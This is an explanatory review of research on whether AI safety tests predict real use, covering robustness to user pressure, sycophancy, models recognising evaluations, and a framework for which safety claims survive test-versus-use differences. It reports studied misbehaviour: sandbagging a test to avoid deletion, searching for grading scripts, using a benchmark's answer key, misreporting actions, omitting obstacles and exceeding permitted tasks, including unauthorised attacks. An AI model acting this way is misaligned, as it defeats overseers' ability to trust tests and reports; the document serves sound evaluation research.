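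The claim about Mistral depends on probes with small samples. The published confidence intervals imply about 50 cases per model, so 72% is 36 out of 50. That is better than chance and suggests that Mistral carried at least some information about the user's attitude. However, 72% was the best result from 32 layers. If the layers were independent, luck alone would produce a result that good in at least one of them about 4% of the time. They are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but 50 cases are too few to distinguish a faint signal from a stronger one that the probe mostly missed.

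A failed probe also doesn't prove that information is absent. A linear probe finds only information arranged in a simple way, at the place in the network where the researcher looks. Cheon also tried a more flexible classifier, which scored 46% on Mistral, and took this as a sign that there was no hidden structure to find. But with so few examples, a flexible classifier may not have had enough to learn from. The user's doubts were in the prompt as ordinary text, so they did reach the model. A simple further check would have been to ask Mistral what the user thought about climate change.

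A model may carry information without using it, so even a perfect probe score does not show that the information affects the model's behaviour. Cheon tested whether it did in Llama with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. When Llama processed a sceptical prompt with activations from the neutral one, its neutral behaviour returned in half of the items, and in 83% of those where the two responses had differed before patching. But the effect was not statistically significant (p = .39), and Cheon could not establish a clean positive control for the method. Cheon also patched only Llama, so the test could not have confirmed the explanation of Mistral's stability.

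This is one preprint about small models, and Cheon leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way. It shows convincingly that three models can all pass while responding very differently to the pressure. The evidence that Mistral passed because it did not register the pressure is much weaker.

### Eight voice models and a frustrated caller

*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) provides better evidence of accidental robustness, because it also tested whether the models could identify the speaker's tone. The study covered eight models that take speech directly, six of them proprietary, and used 353 tasks such as science and mathematics questions. A speech synthesiser read each task in the same voice four times, once for each combination of neutral or frustrated wording and neutral or frustrated tone. The researchers measured whether the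 answers were correct and, in a separate request, told the model to ignore the words and label the speaker's tone.

The frustrated tone had no detectable effect on accuracy in seven of the eight models, but when the wording was neutral, the models labelled that tone as frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips. Human listeners, who heard short excerpts in both tones, classified 65.3% correctly. When the wording was frustrated, the models labelled 40% to 75% of clips as frustrated, and their accuracy changed by no more than 3.9 percentage points. Luo and colleagues therefore count the models as genuinely robust to frustrated wording but not to a frustrated tone.

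The eighth model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, belongs in the last row of the table. Its accuracy rose by 7.7 points when the speaker sounded frustrated, although it almost never reported the frustration.

The researchers also trained probes on the two open models. In the part of the network that processes sound, the probes identified which of two clips had the frustrated tone with 67% and 69% accuracy. Where the model produces its answer, accuracy fell to 61% in one model and to chance in the other. When a voice was strongly frustrated, some of the models were more likely to report frustration if the words were frustrated too. A model can therefore register a signal to different degrees. The signal may fade before it affects the answer, or affect it only with support from something else.

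The speech was synthetic and the frustration mild, so a real angry customer might have a different effect. Luo and colleagues expect that models trained to hear tone better may start to react to it, and they recommend repeating the test on every new version.

### When the right response is to change

An assistant that ignores everything customers add to their questions would pass any test that checks only whether its answers stay the same. It would also be dangerous, because a customer who mentions kidney disease may need a lower dose.

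*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) tests for this by varying evidence and pressure separately. In one scenario, the model judges whether a patient should receive antibiotics. One version of the prompt adds a relevant medical finding, another adds someone who insists on a particular answer, a third adds both, and a fourth adds neither. A good model should respond to the finding and ignore the insistence.

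Guo and Cui also found that telling a model to resist pressure sometimes made it move in the opposite direction. If the pharmacy's assistant had such an instruction, it might reject a correct dose because a customer insisted on it. A tester who counted only how often the assistant gave in would record this as an improvement.

Whether stability is good also depends on whether the first answer was right. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that process images and text, counts stability under pressure only on questions the model first answered correctly. Including the other questions hardly changed the ranking of its 42 models, so the distinction may matter little when comparing models. It matters more when fixing one. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates models that give in despite having the relevant knowledge from models that defer because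 they lack it. The first kind needs more resistance to pressure, and the second needs more knowledge.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied a case close to the pharmacy's. They tested five models that earlier work had shown could match brand names of medicines to generic names almost perfectly. Their requests treated the two names as different drugs, for example by asking why acetaminophen (paracetamol) is safer than Tylenol, which is the same medicine. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied in all 50 cases. Because these models could already match the names, a lack of knowledge could not explain the failures.

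These models are now old, and the weakness could be partly fixed even then. When the prompt allowed refusal and reminded the models to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. Chen and colleagues also retrained two smaller models to refuse, then tried 20 valid requests on each. One complied with 15 and the other with 12, so some of the gain in resistance came with a loss of useful answers.

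### Missing facts and invented ones

To check whether a system notices bad input, testers often leave out a fact it needs. The pharmacy might ask for a child's dose without giving the child's weight, and pass the assistant if it asks for the weight. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) shows why a system that passes this test may still fail to notice false information.

Madiraju wrote two versions of school mathematics problems, each with an unsupported premise added. In one version the premise was useless for the calculation, such as Jones being born in Ohio, and in the other it supplied a usable number, such as Jones selling each item for $3. Four models with roughly 2 to 26 billion parameters were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to object that the question was unanswerable when the premise supplied a number. In one case, a model replied to the Ohio version that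 the problem gave no financial information, but used the $3 in the other version without comment. The model could evidently detect that information was missing, but it didn't object when an invented number was supplied.

This does not prove that the models failed at a task they were given. The premises were unsupported rather than false, and nobody had told the models to reject them. If someone says "given that each costs $3", working out the total is a reasonable response. Madiraju accepts this and limits the claim accordingly.

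A smaller experiment used wrong numbers. When Madiraju removed a number late in a worked solution, a small model still reached the correct answer 97.9% of the time. When a wrong number replaced it, the model did so only 34.5% of the time. The model pointed out the problem in 34% of all the corrupted solutions. The experiment involved a single model, but it directly tested resistance to false information, which a test with missing facts does not. The pharmacy's assistant might always ask for a missing weight and still work out a schedule from a customer's invented limit of 12 tablets a day.

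### How a tester can tell the difference

The first step is to check that the system noticed the pressure. The pharmacy's testers could show the assistant each forged note in a separate conversation and ask what the note says. Asking in the same conversation might draw the assistant's attention to the note and change its answer about the dose. A correct answer in the separate conversation shows that the assistant can read the note when asked to, but it may still have skipped over the note when it recommended a dose.

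If the assistant shows no reaction, testers also need a positive control to check whether their method could have detected one. Kaur's positive control for red teams was a model with a known weakness. Testers can also use a stimulus with a known effect, as drug companies do when they test whether a new medicine lengthens the QT interval, a change in the heartbeat that can be linked to dangerous rhythms. Under guidance from ICH, an international body that harmonises the rules for drug approval, a conventional study that finds no lengthening counts only if it could have detected a change of about 5 milliseconds. To show this, the company uses the same study to test a drug that is known to lengthen the interval.

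The guidance also warns against a control whose effect is too large, because a study that detects a large change may still miss a small one. The experiment with voice models has this weakness, because Luo and colleagues used recordings of actors expressing strong anger as their positive control. Seven of the eight models recognised the anger in 73% to 100% of clips, which shows that most of the models can detect strong emotion, but not that they can detect mild frustration. The eighth recognised it in only 21% of clips, so its failure to report frustration is even weaker evidence about the tone. For the pharmacy, a neatly typed copy of the forged note would be a control with a large effect, and a note in fairly clear handwriting would be closer to the real test.

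Testers should also vary the strength of the pressure, because results under weak pressure can mislead. An assistant that holds up against much stronger pressure than customers will apply has passed a more informative test. For a similar reason, drug companies can often do without a separate positive control if they have data at about twice the highest exposure expected in patients. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), language models acting as judges changed none of 200 decisions when asked again in neutral terms, but changed 49% when someone challenged them. In a second design, where the argument did not always oppose the judge's first decision, the rate was about 19%.

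The wording of the pressure matters as well as its strength. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested three small models with a standard pressure script and with 12 new versions of it by two writers. On average, the models gave way 13 to 29 percentage points less often under the new versions. The comparison used only 23 to 37 questions per model, but the differences are large enough that a tester should not rely on one script.

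Longer conversations and different kinds of questions can reveal further weaknesses. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) put medical questions to ten commercial models and then objected four times, starting with mild confusion and ending with open distrust of AI. One set asked for a yes, no or maybe about research findings, and the other asked for a diagnosis. The table shows how often three of the models still gave their first answer.

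| Model | Research question, after 1 objection | After 4 | Diagnosis, after 1 objection | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.7% | 49.7% | 97.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 | 62.0% | 17.4% | 93.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 14.3% | 41.2% | 4.7% |

A test that stopped after one objection would have missed most of GPT-5's changes of answer on research questions. A test that used only diagnoses would have made GPT-5 look much steadier than it was on research questions, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 was less steady on diagnoses. Newer models have since replaced both. Kim and colleagues also count every change of answer as giving in, even when the new answer is correct, so the pharmacy should give its assistant some good reasons to change its advice as well as bad ones. It should also repeat the test with several medicines, since an assistant that defends the limit for paracetamol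 may not defend the one for warfarin.

### When behaviour is the same in tests and in use

Suppose the pharmacy compares test conversations with real ones, as in the Volkswagen case, and the failure rates match. The assistant may recognise tests and behave the same anyway, or it may be unable to tell them from real conversations. If it can't tell them apart, the match is less reassuring about a later version, which might recognise tests, as some models do, and behave differently in them.

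*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes how a model may represent the difference between a test and ordinary use without acting on it. Its behaviour may also shift because of superficial formatting, even when it has no reusable internal representation of being in a test. Test-like conditions thus play the same role as the forged note, and all four rows of the table are possible.

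Checking whether the assistant recognised a test is harder than checking whether it read a note. Testers can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that the rate of such remarks may not be a reliable measure of recognition. The paper describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, a kind of label in computer code, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. If the model adds the hints but does not mention a test, it has silently treated the task as an evaluation. A tester could use such a model as a positive control for a method meant to detect silent recognition.

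The pharmacy could also make it clearer in stages that the assistant is being tested. It could start with questions copied from real customers, move on to tidy questions that look like test items, and finally announce at the start of each conversation that the conversation is a safety test. The announcement would leave little doubt that the assistant has the information it needs to recognise a test. If it fails as often in the announced tests as it does with customers, the similar failure rates are unlikely to depend on an inability to tell tests from real use.

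## Can AI systems tell that they are being tested, and does it change what they do?

Many recent models can tell a test from ordinary use at least some of the time, but this distorts a test result only if they also behave differently.

Researchers study evaluation awareness in four main ways. They ask a model whether a conversation is a test, count how often it raises the possibility unprompted, look in its internal activations for a distinction between tests and real use, or alter its recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Only the last method can show that awareness affects test results.

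| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether a conversation is a test | The conversation contains cues that the model can use | Whether the model would have noticed them without the question |
| Count unprompted remarks about tests | The model considered the possibility | How often it did so without writing it down |
| Read the activations | The model carries information that separates tests from use | Whether that information affects its answers |
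| Change the model's recognition | Behaviour depends on whatever the experiment changed | Whether the experiment changed anything besides recognition |

### Asking the model

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

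Models have become better at recognising tests since then, but it is unclear by how much. AISI asked Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Anthropic, which makes both models, published the results in its system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Opus 4.6. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the share of evaluations that the models identified rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites the same card for a rise from 72% to 80%. The two accounts may describe different measures, but they leave it uncertain whether Opus 4.6 misses more than half of tests or only a fifth.

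Either way, a model that is asked about something may recognise it even if it missed it at the time, as with the forged doctor's notes. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) add in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that the question mentions testing and so may create the suspicion it is supposed to measure.

### Remarks that nobody asked for

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this text sometimes includes a remark that the task could be a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how common these remarks have become. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, tests AI models for deception and first saw spontaneous remarks of this kind in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases.

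In joint work published in September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI compared an early and a late version of a model from one experimental training run. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results on tasks. The early version made remarks about being tested in 2% of cases and the late version in 20.6%. The late version also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade its work, and sometimes speculated that the stated test was a cover for a different one.

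Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar effect in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers also release intermediate versions. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared three versions in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. Remarks about tests were about equally common after training on example answers and after training on preferences between answers, but became much more common after reinforcement learning with automatically checked results.

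Filtering the training data may not stop models from recognising tests. When Apollo and OpenAI trained models to avoid deception, they removed examples that contained remarks about tests. According to Hobbhahn, the models still made such remarks more often as training went on.

A model can also get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often. In AISI's comparison, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often than Opus 4.5 when asked, but it brought up the possibility of being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A tester who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

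### What the activations contain

Researchers can also look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The probe they used for most of their work had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. When they applied the probe to four sets of prompts from tests for deception, it classed 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in each set as test-like. It also reacted to ordinary users' mathematics questions if they resembled benchmark items, so it may partly be detecting exam style.

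Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a model's activations into readable text. One copy of the model writes a short description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require researchers to decide beforehand what to look for.

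The descriptions of Claude's activations sometimes mentioned a test when Claude's own text did not. Anthropic found signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The figure was below 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

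In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) took 50 random positions from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a grader read a description of the model's activations at each position. They counted a response as showing awareness of being tested if even one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

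Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check these results against what the model actually believed, so they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a chatty request from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. They also used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs. Steering towards "this is a test" raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and steering away lowered it.

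These checks make it likely that the method detects something related to recognition, but the 26% is not an estimate of how often Opus 4.6 recognises the benchmark. Requiring two descriptions out of 50 would lower the figure, and reading more positions would raise it. On a test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer, the method detected less awareness than Claude openly stated, apparently because the 50 positions mostly missed the relevant passage. The descriptions can also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the percentages only to compare tests or conditions.

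Other detectors did poorly in a trial where researchers could check the detectors' answers. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, and the best results of two newer methods were 0.72 and 0.63. Each of the three did no better than chance on at least one set. The methods may be better than these results suggest, because the researchers built them on the original model and applied them to the retrained one. The trial did not include Anthropic's method.

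The section sign also showed which cues this model relied on. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Instructions stating that the model was in real deployment hardly changed the MMLU figure (98.3%), but instructions stating that this was not an evaluation reduced it to 0.1%. The researchers suggest that a model can treat its situation as both deployment and evaluation. If so, telling the pharmacy's assistant that it is now serving customers might not stop it from treating the conversation as a test.

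### Does recognition change behaviour?

Models often behave more safely when they mention being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 52 harmful requests 500 times each. The model refused 63.3% of the time when its text mentioned a test and 36.3% when it did not. But a blatantly dangerous request may look more like a test and also deserve refusal more, so the difference does not prove that suspicion causes refusals. To test whether it does, researchers have to vary the model's suspicion while keeping the request the same.

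Apollo and OpenAI edited the model's reasoning to see whether remarks about being tested affected its behaviour. Covert actions, such as withholding information the user needs, became more common when they removed these remarks, and less common when they inserted remarks from another transcript into reasoning that had none. Hobbhahn describes the change as statistically clear but does not give its size. He also notes that the remarks did not account for all of the behaviour, perhaps because deleting them does not fully remove the model's recognition that it is being tested.

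Zhuang and Aranguri's attempt to remove such remarks supports this explanation. They cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before it mentioned a test, then let the model continue. In about two-thirds of cases, the model still made a similar remark, more than half the time in the next sentence.

Other researchers change a model's internal activations directly. According to Hobbhahn, when Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more often. One would expect this if the model had been behaving better because it was suspicious, but Hobbhahn says that questions about cause and effect remain.

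Feng and colleagues show why such results are hard to interpret. In the open model QwQ-32B, they identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences. They then fixed these neurons at their average activity in the other sentences. Doing this to 5,000 neurons reduced the rate of remarks about tests to 1.4% or less in QwQ-32B and the three versions of OLMo 3. The rate had been between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark.

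Holding 30,000 of these neurons steady also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests, even on questions where it did not mention a test with or without the intervention. On those questions, its refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues then divided the drop in refusals into three parts. The missing remarks explained at most 4% to 10% of it, an amount the researchers could not distinguish from zero. About half came from suppressing neurons that represent being tested but also contribute directly to refusal. Unstated awareness accounted for at most the remaining 39% to 47%. A researcher who suppresses awareness and sees more harmful behaviour may therefore have partly disabled the model's refusals instead. The Sonnet 4.5 result could have the same problem.

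The effect also differs between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steering changed the success rate of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B by 7.5 percentage points. Unexpectedly, steering towards ordinary use made the model safer and steering towards a test made it riskier. Steering with random patterns of the same kind had no such effect. To find out whether awareness distorts the pharmacy's results, an assessor would therefore need an experiment on the pharmacy's own model.

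### A test of ability or a test of restraint

A model may suspect that it is being tested on what it can do or on what it will refuse to do. The pharmacy's assistant has a reason to answer a question about fatal doses if it takes the question for part of a pharmacology exam, but a reason to refuse if it suspects a safety check.

Zhuang and Aranguri found this difference in Qwen3-32B. On the 55 harmful requests that had drawn the most remarks about tests, the model refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of ability, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of safety.

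They then tested whether the remark itself made a difference. For each of 52 requests, they took one response whose reasoning did not mention a test, cut the reasoning off at a random point and inserted a sentence that began "Wait, the user might be testing". The model continued from there 50 times. The table shows the effect of some of the ways that sentence ended.

| How the inserted sentence ended | Kind of test | Requests refused |
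|---|---|---|
| (original responses, no insertion) | None | 42.3% |
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | Ability | 48.8% |
| "if I follow their instructions" | Ability | 53.0% |
| "me" | Unspecified | 58.7% |
| "my boundaries" | Safety | 60.4% |
| "if I can generate such content" | Ability | 61.6% |
| "if I'll generate harmful content" | Safety | 68.5% |
| "my ability to refuse" | Safety | 70.7% |

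The refusal rate was higher with every inserted sentence than in the original responses, so on this evidence suspecting a test of either ability or safety would make a system look safer in a safety test than in ordinary use. The smallest increase, to 42.3%, could be due to chance, since it comes from only 52 responses. The sentences about safety led to more refusals than the unspecified "testing me", and most of the sentences about ability led to fewer.

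The effect of the safety sentences also depends heavily on their wording. Only two of the six raised refusals by more than three points over "testing me", and those two mention refusing or harmful content, which comes close to telling the model what to do. The sentences about ability do not hint at the response in this way, and four of the five lowered refusals by a statistically significant amount. Zhuang and Aranguri saw similar trends in a second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, but they used the same set of requests.

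A test report that gives only the total number of a model's remarks about being tested does not show whether those remarks concern safety or ability. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B towards awareness of being tested, the share of its remarks that concerned only safety fell from 43.9% to 19.4%, while the share that concerned only ability rose from 28.9% to 57.0%.

### Suspicion in ordinary use

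Models sometimes suspect a test when they are responding to real users. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the original Qwen3.5-27B remarked in 9.5% of its responses to WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, that someone might be testing it. The rate for HarmBench was not much higher, at 14.0%. Some of WildChat's anonymous users tried to get around the chatbot's safety rules, so in a sense the suspicion was sometimes correct. This may help explain why the WildChat rate is so much higher than the rate of under 1% for claude.ai, though the two studies also used different models and measured awareness differently.

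If a model suspects a test equally often in tests and in use, suspicion alone won't make its test results misleading. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant never gives a dangerous answer when it suspects a test, and test and customer conversations are otherwise alike. If it suspects a test in 26% of test conversations and 1% of real ones, dangerous answers will be about a third more common in use than in the test (0.99 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.34). The upper bound of 0.30% from 1,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer would then rise to 0.40% for customers. If the assistant instead suspects a test in 90% of test conversations, dangerous answers will be about ten times as common in use, and the bound will rise to about 3%.

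### Awareness without a plan to deceive

Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, a model that behaves better in tests need not be trying to deceive anyone. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with internal features related to sycophancy and to scheming. Both kinds of feature raised its evaluation awareness by similar amounts. Models trained to be more sycophantic also seemed better at noticing cues that they were being tested. A tendency to give people what they seem to expect may therefore be enough to make a model recognise tests and behave better in them.

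Feng and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the increase during reinforcement learning. A model that is rewarded for scoring well with a grader may learn to predict what graders reward, and come to recognise tests as a by-product. They have not tested this idea, although it would fit the behaviour of the model that searched for its grading script.

Some behaviour does look strategic. O'Brien describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note stating that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The experiment shows that a model can act on what it believes a test is for, but not how often models do so without being given a reason to fail.

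## Which safety claims survive when behaviour depends on the test setting?

When a system behaves differently in tests and in use, its test results can still prove that it can do something, but they may misrepresent how often it does so in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a method for working out which claims still hold. It starts by measuring the difference in behaviour, which they call the Evaluation Differential (ED).

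### Two rates instead of one

The ED compares how often a system shows a behaviour in two settings:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the rate under test-like conditions and P_D is the rate under conditions like ordinary use. The tasks are the same in both, but the setting differs, for example in the system's standing instructions, the tools it can use or the format of the request. The pharmacy's testers might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, first as an exam item and then as a hurried message from a customer. If the assistant gives dangerous answers to 1% of such exam items and 3% of such messages, the ED is 1 − 3 = −2 percentage points. For a harmful behaviour, a negative ED means the system does worse in use than in the test.

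Graders have to apply the same rules in both settings, or a difference in grading will look like a difference in behaviour. Each behaviour also has its own ED. An assistant could recommend the same doses in both settings but refuse questions about overdoses more often in tests.

The definition does not require the system to recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite AISI's research on sycophancy, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question. Whatever its cause, such a difference limits what an assessor can conclude from a test that used only one phrasing.

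### Why an average cannot reveal the difference

Vishwarupe and colleagues use two imaginary systems to prove that an assessor cannot work out the ED from a score averaged over both settings. Suppose the behaviour is refusing to explain a fatal dose, and the assessor holds half the conversations in each setting.

| | Refuses in test-like conversations | Refuses in ordinary ones | Average | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
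| System A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| System B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

System A refuses every request from testers and none from customers, while System B refuses half the requests from each group. If both groups make the same number of requests, each system has an average refusal rate of 50%. More conversations would only make the estimate of that average more precise. To tell the systems apart, the assessor has to report the refusal rates for testers and customers separately.

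The proof is simple arithmetic. In practice the problem is usually worse, because a typical pre-launch test contains only test-like conversations, so it measures P_T and provides no evidence about P_D. System A would score 100% on such a test.

### Four verdicts on a claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues give each safety claim one of four verdicts, depending on the claim's logical form and what the assessor knows about the ED.

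| Verdict | Claims it typically applies to | When it applies | What the assessor can still claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Existence claims and some bounds | The difference cannot undermine the claim | The original claim, for the conditions of the test |
| Degraded | Prevalence claims | The rates differ, perhaps by an unknown amount | A rough range for use, or a bound if the direction is known |
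| Inverted | Threshold claims | The difference puts the rate in use on the wrong side of the limit | That the system met the limit in the test |
| Undetermined | Any claim | Nobody can estimate the difference | Nothing firm about use until there is more evidence |

A single result can support both a stable and a degraded claim. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that on some questions in BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on a benchmark, identified which one, then found and used its answer key. The model did produce those answers under those conditions, so the existence claim is stable. The claim about how well it does research is degraded, because customers' questions have no answer key.

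Some upper bounds also hold when the setting changes. If a test provokes a harmful behaviour more often than ordinary use does, the rate in the test is an upper bound on the rate in use. A red team that puts more pressure on the system than any customer would might provide such a bound, but the assessor has to check that the pressure actually raises the rate.

For a threshold claim, the assessor rearranges the definition of ED to get the rate in use, P_D = P_T − ED, where P_T is the rate in testing. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example with made-up figures, in which a model misbehaves in 5% of test cases and the limit for use is 10%. If the ED is −20 points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the model passes the test but exceeds the limit in use. Because the test rate is only 5 points below the limit, any ED below −5 points would put the rate in use above the limit.

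The same calculation works for the pharmacy, again with invented figures. The pharmacy's limit is 1 dangerous conversation in 100, and the assistant met it in testing by giving no dangerous answers in 1,000 conversations. The testers then rewrite the same 1,000 tasks as customers would have typed them, and the pharmacists find 25 dangerous answers. The ED is 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 points. If the conversations are independent, the 95% range for the rate in use is about 1.6% to 3.7%. The whole range is above the limit, so the claim is inverted. With 14 dangerous answers, the range would be about 0.8% to 2.3%, which includes the limit, so the pharmacy could not say whether the assistant met it.

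Vishwarupe and colleagues also define a normalised ED, which divides the difference by the typical spread of the scores to let assessors compare different behaviours. For the pharmacy's 25 dangerous answers it is about −0.2, which researchers conventionally call a small effect, even though a 2.5% rate means 25,000 dangerous conversations in a million. The plain difference is the better guide for rare and serious failures, and Vishwarupe and colleagues treat it as the main figure.

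Assessors cannot assume that a harmful behaviour will be rarer in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about how a scenario is graded or overseen, outside the scenario's own story. To the company's surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It suspects that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it overstated how often they ignored warnings.

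### A model that failed its tests

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which were not identified in Jain's newspaper interview.

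These failures show that GPT-6.1 Astra can misreport its actions and exceed its permissions, and no ED could change that. The comparison with its predecessor is less secure, because the difference in failure rates carries over to ordinary use only if the test setting affected both models in roughly the same way. OpenAI could withhold the model without settling this because it had already seen behaviour it was unwilling to release. A decision to launch would have depended on how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

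Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early, and that Jain found it hard to balance this persistence with staying within permitted limits.

Tests of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, show that a claim about how often a model misbehaves depends much more on the test than a claim that it can misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI found the opposite order in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with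 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's 0% and AISI's 29.2% do not contradict each other, because they come from different tasks. Neither is the general rate at which GPT-6 Astra exceeds its limits. AISI's result is enough to prove that the model can exceed them, and OpenAI's result is not evidence against this.

Even an existence claim has to include the test conditions. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may sometimes have acted as it did because it knew it was in a simulation. A model that attacks targets it believes are fake might not attack real ones. AISI still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, because in some runs the model attacked after testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds.

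OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model scored level with GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. However, the new model more often left out known obstacles when describing its work, and it showed more signs of evaluation awareness. The omissions are failures, so they still support existence claims. The level scores are harder to interpret, because a model that recognises more of its tests could score the same as its predecessor and behave worse in use.

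### How a TRACE audit works

Vishwarupe and colleagues set out an audit procedure called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). An auditor applies it to an existing test to produce a narrower version of the original safety claim instead of a new score.

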